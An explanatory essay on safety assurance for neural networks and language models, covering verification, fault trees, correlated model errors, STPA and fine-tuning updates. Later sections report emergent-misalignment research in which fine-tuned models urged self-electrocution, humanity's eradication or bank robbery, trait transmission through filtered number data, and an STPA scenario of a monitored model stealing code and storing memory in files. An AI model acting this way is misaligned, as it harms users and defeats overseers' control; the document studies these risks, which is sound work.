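A more serious limitation is that most of the image problems concern robustness, which means that small changes to an image don't change the label. In one set, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Bloomfield and Rushby object that safety depends on accurate perception, not on robustness. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, a robustness proof may only confirm that it makes the same mistake in very similar images.

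Proofs tied to correct labels cover fewer images. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0%, the winning tool could prove that the answer stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. These proofs cover only small changes to labelled photographs, not everything a camera might see on the road.

Language models have too many possible inputs to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every permitted input. A proof is practical only if someone can describe the permitted inputs compactly, for instance with a grammar, and chatbot users do not restrict their prompts to a grammar.

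The sentence classifier in the table shows how far current methods are from verifying a language model. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then decides, for example, whether the sentence is a particular kind of medical question. The tools verify the small network for a region that contains a sentence and a set of automatically generated paraphrases. The proof does not cover the language model, and another paraphrase might fall outside the region.

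### What is a pedestrian?

Some researchers doubt that engineers could write a full specification for perception, even with unlimited computing power. Spanfelner and colleagues, whose work Salay and colleagues drew on, asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. It would have to determine which images contain a pedestrian. People recognise pedestrians easily without applying a definition, and any rule about shape or posture has exceptions, such as a pedestrian in a wheelchair, under an umbrella or lying in the road. Developers therefore supply examples instead of a rule, but the examples don't specify what the network should do with other images.

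The categories can matter in practice. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's account, in the last 5.6 seconds the car classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and it never established where she was heading. They attribute this to a poor method of combining the sensors. The case also supports a reply to Spanfelner and colleagues. The car only needed to detect that something was moving into its path, which is easier to specify than whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian.

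The usual reply is that a partial specification can still be useful. SMIRK's limit of 7% on missed pedestrians doesn't define a pedestrian, but people can test against it as long as they agree on how to label the test images. A proof would also require a mathematical description of the images in question, so the partial specifications that tools can prove tend to concern numbers with clear meanings. In the 2026 competition, the aerospace company Collins submitted networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. The tools had to prove, among other things, that the estimate lies in an expected range for certain ranges of sensor readings.

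Another set of problems in the competition defines images mathematically, as the outputs of a network. This network takes a distance and four other numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools treat the two as one network and try to prove that the estimate is close to the original distance. This specifies a perception task without defining what a vehicle looks like. But the proof covers only pictures that the first network can produce, and someone still has to show that real camera images resemble them.

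### Working out what a network must guarantee

When a network is one component of a designed system, engineers can use the rest of the system to calculate what the network has to do. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A conventional controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

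Păsăreanu and colleagues modeled only the controller and the movement of the aircraft, leaving out the network and the camera. They divided position and heading into three zones each. With perfect estimates, this model was always safe. They then allowed the estimates to take any value and used a program to find which sequences of estimates could lead to a violation. Ruling out exactly those sequences gives the *weakest assumption*, the least demanding condition on the network that still guarantees safety.

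Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and pointing right, so it must turn left. If the network wrongly reports a central position but the correct heading, or a straight heading but the correct position, the controller still turns left and the error does no harm. If the network reports that the aircraft is both central and straight, the controller continues straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The resulting specification forbids only the errors that matter, and it doesn't require a definition of what a centre line looks like.

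The method still leaves one contract to prove, which is that the camera and the network always satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider that proof infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely. They propose instead to check the network's estimates against the assumption during operation. When they simulated such checks, using TaxiNet's error rates on 11,108 images, the probability of a violation approached 1 as the aircraft kept going, though it rose more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. Such checks could keep the aircraft safe, but they would eventually have to interrupt its journey.

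All of this depends on having a separate controller to analyse. If a single network turned images directly into steering commands, the weakest assumption would be that it always chooses safe commands, which only restates the engineers' original requirement.

### A specification for a language model's behaviour

AI companies do write specifications for their language models. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. It covers the behaviour of the whole model but sets no requirements for layers or groups of neurons. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

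The distinction between intent and correctness still applies to a document like OpenAI's Model Spec. Suppose a model tells a parent how to give a child a dangerous dose of medicine. If the Model Spec permits that answer, the specification is at fault and OpenAI should change it. If the Model Spec forbids it, the model has failed to follow its specification and needs further training or outside safeguards. OpenAI can ask whether the specification or the model is at fault without knowing anything about the inside of the model.

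The Model Spec is much less useful for a proof. A verifier could check that a dose stays below a number, but no formula defines care. Readers could also disagree about whether an answer shows enough care, and then even a test has no clear result. Engineers refine a specification by adding detail as they get closer to the implementation, whereas the October revision removed much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. The change may well produce better answers, but it leaves more of the interpretation to the model that the specification is supposed to constrain.

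### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for formal verification of advanced AI is "Guaranteed Safe AI", which Dalrymple and colleagues put forward in 2024. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

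This proposal doesn't require a network with understandable parts. A verifier could treat the network as a whole, as the tools for ACAS Xu do, or check a plan or program that the AI system produces. The proposal also addresses a gap in the ACAS Xu proofs. Katz and colleagues showed that certain networks give the advice their specifications require, but not that aircraft following the advice avoid each other. Proving that requires a model of how the aircraft move.

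Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals of this kind "speculative". They think the understanding needed to rule out faults in AI components is currently out of reach. A proof about the whole system might not require all of that understanding, so their objection is strongest for large networks that no existing tool can verify. Better tools could weaken the objection, and AI is already helping to build them. A team at Stony Brook University took two months to build Vibecheck, the second-placed tool in the 2026 competition, with the AI programming assistant Claude Code.

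The world model is harder to justify, because a faster verifier cannot show that the model is accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby say that identifying the right assumptions about the environment is often the most error-prone part of engineering, even for conventional systems. For a braking system, the world model would need to cover tyres, wet roads and people who step out from behind parked cars. For a language model that gives advice, it would need to predict what people do after they read an answer.

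The competition already includes small problems with the same three parts. In one, the tools try to prove that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. The world model is a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so a successful proof shows only that the controller works for the approximation. Whether it works for a real drone depends on how closely the approximation matches the drone's actual flight, which engineers have to measure.

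## Fault trees and the independence of failures

Engineers rarely have a proof for every component that it never breaks its specification within a stated range, so they also need to know which failures, alone or together, could cause an accident, and how likely that is. The best-known tool for this is the fault tree, a diagram that shows how lower-level failures can combine to cause an unwanted event. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised it in 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry later adopted it.

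### From an accident down to its causes

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) sets out fault tree analysis for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The analyst starts with the accident, or top event, and works back to its causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them when all of them must occur. The analyst stops at basic events, which are failures that need no further analysis, ideally because engineers already know how often they happen.

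Take the braking system with separate components and add a second detector that uses radar. The car should brake if either detector reports a pedestrian. A simple tree looks like this:

- Top event: the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its lane (OR)
  - Neither detector reports the pedestrian (AND)
    - The camera detector misses the pedestrian
    - The radar detector misses the pedestrian
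  - The planner does not request braking
  - The brake controller does not apply the pressure

A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would prevent the accident. This tree has three minimal cut sets: both detectors missing the pedestrian, the planner failing, and the controller failing. Engineers examine single-event cut sets most closely, because nothing else in the system makes up for that failure.

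The analyst multiplies the probabilities of events under an AND gate if the events are independent, and adds the probabilities of events under an OR gate if the events are rare. Suppose each detector misses one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion when the car has to brake. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same demand once in a million demands. If the planner fails twice in a million demands and the controller once, the top event has a probability of about four in a million.

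Now suppose that both detectors share a power supply, which fails five times in a million demands. With C and R for the camera and radar misses and P for the loss of power, Boolean algebra gives

(C or P) and (R or P) = P or (C and R)

The power supply is therefore a minimal cut set by itself, and the probability of the top event rises to nine in a million. An analyst who calculated each detector's branch separately and multiplied the results would still get about one in a million for both detectors failing, instead of six in a million.

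Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. The analyst takes one component at a time, lists the ways it can fail, and works out how each failure would affect the system.

| Component | Failure mode | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | Misses a pedestrian | None if the radar detector reports the pedestrian |
| Camera detector | Reports a pedestrian who is not there | Brakes hard for no reason |
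| Power supply | Delivers no power | Both detectors stop, so the car does not brake |

An FMEA can reveal an accident that nobody had thought of as a top event, such as the unnecessary braking in the second row. But it usually covers failures one at a time, so engineers use fault trees to find dangerous combinations.

### Failures with a shared cause

The power supply is in the tree because someone noticed that the detectors share it. The diagram omits other shared causes. For example, the same technician may have misaligned both detectors, or both may come from a bad batch. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common-cause failures as failures of multiple components from shared root causes. In practice, analysts add them to a model to represent important dependences that the tree does not show explicitly. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first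 guidance on modelling them to a US reactor safety study of 1975.

The simplest model uses a beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause and disable all the redundant components at once. If each of two detectors misses a demand with probability p, then

P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.0009², or about one in 10,000. When a tenth of the failures are shared, the pair fails about a hundred times as often as it would if all failures were independent. The table gives the number of joint misses per million demands.

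| Beta factor | Two detectors | Three detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A third detector hardly helps unless β is almost zero. The model is crude, since some causes might disable two detectors but not the third, and NRC guidance lists more detailed alternatives. If engineers know nothing about the dependence, they can only say that the joint rate is at most one in 1,000, the rate for either detector alone, so they need to know how the failures are related before they can claim any benefit from the second detector.

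To show by direct testing, with 95% confidence, that the joint rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million demands without a joint miss. Assuming independence is attractive because it seems to make such a test unnecessary. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify this assumption for separately written programs at the reliability that life-critical systems need. They also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to accept it as an axiom.

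A quantitative fault tree therefore depends on two premises about design: that engineers can identify the basic events, and that they know how those events depend on each other. Safety guidance is fairly explicit about the second premise. According to Salay and colleagues, the car standard highly recommends "independent parallel redundancy" for its strictest safety grade. The first premise is easier to overlook because an FMEA can't begin without a list of components.

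### What could fail inside a network

An analyst who tried to extend the tree into the single-network brake might write a basic event such as "neuron 212 outputs 0.3 instead of 0.7", but nobody specified 0.7, so there is no reason to call 0.3 a failure. A damaged memory chip that changes a weight would be a proper basic event. Salay and colleagues classify such faults as conventional because they affect the machinery that runs the network. The faults they consider specific to machine learning are in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training data. Such a fault can help explain why a network fails to detect people in wheelchairs, but it isn't a component failure that occurs at some rate while the car is driving.

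Identifying groups of neurons by experiment is not enough to build a fault tree. In the experiments on formal reasoning, disrupting such a group could do far more damage when it carried misleading signals than when it was silent. An analyst would have to know which of these corresponds to a real failure, and how often that failure happens.

The probability of failure also means something different for a network. A valve may open today and stick tomorrow under the same conditions, but a network with fixed weights gives the same command whenever it receives the same image. "One miss in 1,000" therefore describes how often the car encounters images that the network gets wrong. If the car moves to a foggier region, that rate can change even though the network has not.

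Salay and colleagues nevertheless see no need to change the standard's recommendations on failure analysis. They argue that a fault in a trained component can only raise its error rate, so the component has one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. Most software failures also take that form.

Every failure of a network seen from outside can be described as "incorrect output", but a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is useful because it separates kinds of incorrect output that have different effects. The list is short for a pedestrian detector and much longer for a language model that advises on medicines. The model might recommend a dose that is too high, invent a medicine, or recommend a normal dose of the wrong medicine. A program that rejects high doses would catch the first error, and a database of medicines would catch the second, but the third would pass both checks.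 An analyst who labelled all three "incorrect output" could not tell which safeguards work.

In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), three language models read official web pages about chemicals and listed the hazard codes for each substance. A majority vote decided on each code separately. If one model omits the first code and another omits the second, each code still has two votes and the final list is correct. If both omit the same code, the final list lacks it. Two models give incorrect outputs in both cases, but the system fails only in the second.

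### Programs that repeat each other's mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority answer wins. Engineers hoped that versions written separately would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of this idea. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

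Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

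The students shared certain misconceptions. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer left out the 180-degree case. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed affected programs from both universities. They didn't blame the specification, which other researchers had already used and corrected. They concluded that N-version programming might still work, but could be less reliable than predicted by assuming that the programs fail independently.

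In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the initial tests, and 27 of those then made no errors on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

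Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues tried a majority vote with every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the rest failed on about 416 inputs each, roughly as many as a typical faulty program did alone. The vote corrected a mistake unless a second program in the group shared it. More than half of the single-program failures came from one especially bad program, which any two good ones could outvote.

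### Language models that are wrong together

Two components can fail together even if neither affects the other and they have no broken part in common. Suppose that 1% of a car's demands occur in fog, where each detector misses 9% of pedestrians, and that in clear weather each misses one in 10,000. Overall, each detector still misses about one in 1,000. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, the joint rate is

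0.01 × 0.09² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.000081

This is about one in 12,000, or 81 times what multiplying the overall rates would give. Fog is simply hard for both of them.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports a similar effect among copies of one language model. Three copies each judged the same teammate in a cooperative task. Depending on the model, all three were wrong 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as expected if their errors were independent, mostly because some cases were harder than others. When a case came without a hint, most copies chose the option listed first.

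Using different models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. On average, 66% of program pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. A majority vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 27% if all three came from the same model. Changing the prompt made little difference. The best pair of models produced fully correct results 97% of the time, slightly less than the 98% that the stronger of the two achieved alone.

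Salay and colleagues suggested using several pedestrian recognisers with different training data and treating disagreement as a warning. This works only when the recognisers make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. These figures don't measure how often two models are both wrong, but they show that comparing the models' answers would miss many of the joint errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, below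 the best single model's 91%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98% of the questions.

Human experts' errors are also correlated, but apparently less strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee counts as an error for everyone.

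We can compare such correlations with the beta factor. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average correlation of 0.46 between the errors of 15 models on a mixture of standard tests. If two models each get 10% of the questions wrong, a correlation of 0.46 means that they are both wrong on

0.1² + 0.46 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.051

or about 5% of the questions, instead of the 1% that independence would give. This corresponds to a beta factor of nearly 0.5, five times the value in the detector example. It may not apply to rare failures, though, which are the ones that matter most in a safety analysis.

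Even accurate correlations between pairs of events don't determine how often three or more events in a cut set occur together. Suppose that three detectors each miss ten of 1,000 demands, and that every pair has exactly one miss in common. If the three pairs share the same demand, all three detectors miss it. If each pair shares a different demand, the three never miss together. The figures for the pairs are identical, but a car that brakes when any detector reports a pedestrian fails once in the first case and never in the second. Chen found that a prediction based on pairs was too low in practice. All 67 models in a larger sample were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

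Buying models from different companies does not reliably make their failures independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that switching to a different model reduced joint failures in all six comparisons, but choosing one from another company had no consistent further benefit. The experiment included only one alternative model from the same company and one from another, so it is weak evidence about companies in general. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives some reasons to expect the result, noting that companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same earlier models, and evaluate their models on the same tests.

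When components of designed hardware fail together, engineers can often trace the failures to something the components share, such as a cable or power supply, and give each component its own. With language models, engineers can measure how often two models fail together on a set of questions, but the cause may lie in training data that neither model's developer has published. In that case, they have no good way to predict whether the models will fail together as often on new questions.

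### Accidents in which nothing breaks

One could object that fault trees never suited software, so trained networks have taken little away. The sociologist Charles Perrow and Nancy Leveson, who helped run the 1986 experiment, have argued that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that work as intended. In the timing mismatch described earlier, for example, the detector and the planner both meet their specifications, but the car brakes too late. A tree built from component failures has no basic event for this mismatch, and an analyst could add one only after noticing it.

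The objection is largely right, which means training makes an old problem worse rather than creating a new one. In a designed system, engineers can search for mismatches by comparing the interface descriptions. The single-network brake has no internal interfaces to compare. If how it processes shadows interferes with how it estimates distance, engineers will see only a late or missing brake command. They can still study how the network interacts with the driver, the sensors and the rest of the car.

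### Starting from control loops

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for studying these interactions. It treats accidents as a result of inadequate control, whether or not a component has failed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four stages:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
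2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what those commands act on, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe.
4. They look for scenarios that could explain each unsafe command.

In the third stage, analysts consider whether a command could be missing when needed, harmful when given, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied for the wrong duration. With an emergency brake, the car might not brake for a pedestrian, might brake when nobody is there, might brake too late, or might release the brake too soon. The list is the same for both versions of the braking system because both give brake commands. The fourth stage is harder for the single network. In the version with separate components, analysts can ask whether the planner had an outdated position, but the single network has no declared position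 to check.

Mylius applied the method to a published scenario in which an AI company uses a language model for internal research without knowing whether it can be trusted. Mylius analysed the risk that the model would steal confidential code. The control structure included the model, the software around it, two monitoring models, a human auditor and the security team. One unsafe command was a late shutdown. The security team might detect an attempted theft but delay stopping the model because managers want an urgent project finished and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. No device or program has to break for this to happen, so an analyst looking only for failed components could easily miss it.

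Mylius argues that STPA can find causes that an unstructured discussion might miss, but acknowledges that other systematic methods might find them too. The study did not compare STPA with another method on the same system, so it shows that STPA is usable but not how much it adds. In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months identified defects in a system. Doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it cannot show that a system meets a numerical target. Mylius considers the lack of probabilities reasonable when there is little data on severe AI accidents.

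STPA assumes less about design than a fault tree does. It doesn't require identifiable parts inside the model or failure rates, and it doesn't multiply probabilities, so failures needn't be independent. But it still assumes identifiable parts and confined interaction in the system around the model, because analysts must identify the controllers, list the commands each can give, and draw the channels through which they affect each other. STPA asks whether each command is missing, harmful, late or too long. These questions give much less guidance for a language model that can write and run programs than for a brake controller with one kind of command, because the model's single command, "run this program", could do almost anything. The model may also use a channel in a way its designers didn't intend, and analysts can add such a channel to the diagram only if they think of it. In one of Mylius's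 scenarios, the model stores information in ordinary files to get around the regular clearing of its memory.

### The whole network as one basic event

A fault tree can still be sound if it treats the entire network as a single basic event. The analyst has to define the failure at the network's boundary, for example as "does not report a pedestrian within 50 metres", and measure its rate on demands that resemble real use. Wherever an AND gate combines the network with another component, the analyst also needs separate evidence for how often both fail together, or a cautious upper limit on that rate. The rest of the tree can consist of ordinary components. This approach would suit a system like SMIRK, in which a trained recogniser works alongside a radar and a conventional brake manager.

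Tunctürk and colleagues analysed their chemical hazard system in this way. They treated each language model as one basic event and included the voting program as another, because it can also fail. If v is the probability that the voting program fails, then

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two models fail)

Adding models can never bring the result below v. If the voting program failed on 5% of requests, the group would be no better than its second-best model alone, at least by the more optimistic estimates. The formula slightly overstates how often the vote fails, because the system does not fail when two models omit different codes.

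In the experiment, each of the three models read pages about nine substances ten times. The best model made no errors, while the other two made 7 and 30. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 errors. The remaining one got through because a server fault had removed one model from the vote and another model then left out a code. The fault tree had no event for voting with only two models, so the analysis had missed a failure path even in this small system. The sample was also smaller than it looks, because all seven errors by one model concerned the same substance. The team concluded that voting protected against the weakest model but did not clearly outperform the best one.

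A tree of this kind adds little for the single-network brake. The network, the camera, the power supply and the brakes are each a minimal cut set. If the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the car fails at least that often, and engineers cannot use the tree to divide that rate into causes they could deal with separately.

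## Updates: reusing evidence about an earlier version

A failure rate, a test result or a proof describes one version of a system. Engineers change a safety-critical system throughout its life to fix faults or add features, and repeating all the assurance work after every change would cost too much. They therefore work out which evidence a change could have affected and reuse the rest.

### Following a change through the design

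In a change impact analysis, engineers use the declared interfaces to find every component that depends, directly or indirectly, on the one they changed. They retest the changed component and its dependents, repeat the tests of the assembled system, and keep the remaining evidence. If the team rewrites the planner in the braking system with separate components, the detector's test results still apply, but the engineers must check whether the new planner sends the brake controller anything the old one never did, such as requests that switch rapidly between braking and releasing.

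Changes around a component can also affect whether earlier evidence still applies. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European aviation regulator expects an impact analysis whenever a manufacturer changes the computer that runs a trained network. Earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

A modular safety case applies the same idea to the argument. Each module contains the argument for one component, including what that component guarantees to the others and what it requires from them. In the earlier example, the detector guaranteed distances correct to within 1 metre and at most 0.2 seconds old, and the car stopped with 3.5 metres to spare. If a new detector meets the same guarantee, the other modules remain valid. If its distances can be 0.3 seconds old, the engineers have to reopen the planner's argument, because the car can now travel 5.8 metres while relying on an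 old distance. Braking then begins at 32 − 1 − 5.8 = 25.2 metres. The car needs 23.6 metres, so it still stops in time, but it would not if the distances were 0.4 seconds old.

Both practices depend on changes being local. An impact analysis allows for effects that spread, but only along dependencies that engineers have recorded. This assumption is often reasonable for ordinary software, because compilers and similar tools can find many dependencies automatically.

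In the single-network brake, every command depends on all the layers, so changing any weight means retesting the whole network. Retraining can change all the weights. Salay and colleagues add that training can produce a structurally different network even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. An impact analysis of such a network is still correct, but it doesn't reduce the retesting. Engineers could retest less only with evidence that retraining on one task doesn't change behaviour on other tasks.

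### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that changing one part of a machine learning system often affects the rest. They called this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applied it to changes in a model's inputs, its training settings and the selection of its data.

Even in a very small model, replacing one component and retraining can change how the model uses the others. Suppose a program estimates distance as a weighted average of a camera reading and a radar reading, and training chooses the weights that minimise the squared error. If the two sensors' errors are independent and have the same variance, each reading gets a weight of 0.5. The engineers then install a better radar with a quarter of the variance. The best weights are proportional to one over the variance,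 so retraining gives the radar 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and the camera 0.2, although the camera has not changed. A radar error of 10 metres now shifts the estimate by 8 metres instead of 5, so earlier tests of what happens when the radar is wrong no longer apply.

Fine-tuning language models is a more worrying case. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and customers then often fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) tested the effect of this using Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat both gave more harmful responses on average afterwards. The 2023 researchers had first removed examples related to safety, including 1,902 of Alpaca's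 52,000, to represent a developer who takes no precautions. The result therefore applies most directly to developers who are careless but have no harmful intent and use no harmful data.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user, led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this side effect emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harmful answers included instructions for users to electrocute themselves and arguments for eradicating humanity.

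Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by having another language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives Betley and colleagues' figures as 20% on eight questions they had selected and 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance.

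The original study had two controls. One used secure code, and the other used the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect appeared in neither. The second control suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the incorrect answers in any subject, but not after training on the correct ones. When asked how to make money quickly, the model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for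 wrong answers had a similar effect.

Other models vary widely in their susceptibility. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, repeating each run with a different random seed. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned from insecure code both times. Both have more than 200 billion weights, and larger models were generally more susceptible.

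Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size among eight models of 4 to 70 billion weights. They trained each on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did nearly seven points worse on ordinary tests.

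Training data may explain part of the disagreement about model size. Schreiber and Goldstein's main experiment used insecure code, and Wang and colleagues had found that bad advice causes more misalignment than code does. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model with only 7 billion weights gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice.

### Can engineers predict where the effects will go?

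An engineer who knew in advance which behaviours a fine-tune would alter could still do an impact analysis. Wang and colleagues attribute the spread of misalignment beyond the fine-tuning topic to characters that the model learned from its original training text. In their explanation, training on bad advice strengthens whatever makes the model write like a reckless or malicious character who would give such advice, which also brings out the character's other habits. As evidence, they found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity, which they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it increased misalignment, and suppressing it reduced misalignment. If they are right, a learned character connects car advice to bank robbery, and a list of dependencies would not show that connection.

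Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts was to its activity on the training examples. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. Changing the data's format, for example by turning medical advice into code with the same content, cut misalignment by about half on average.

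A distance measure that engineers can calculate before training comes close to the map an impact analysis needs. But Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the harm over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer where the correlation was strongest, so predictions for a single prompt would be worse. Engineers could use the distances to decide what to test first, but they could not safely skip the distant prompts, because a low average harm can include a rare and very dangerous answer.

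Reading the training data may not help much either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers used a misaligned model to generate sequences of numbers, then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned, even though a reviewer would have seen only numbers.

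### Fine-tunes that seemed to stay contained

The effects of many fine-tunes do not spread in this way. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and misalignment hardly rose. Correct data therefore lowers the risk, but the 2023 results on Alpaca and Dolly show that harmless data does not guarantee safety.

Mixing ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data also helps limit misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes fine-tuning two models separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, with ordinary chat making up half of each dataset. Five of the six fine-tuned models showed negligible misalignment on ten standard questions, and the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

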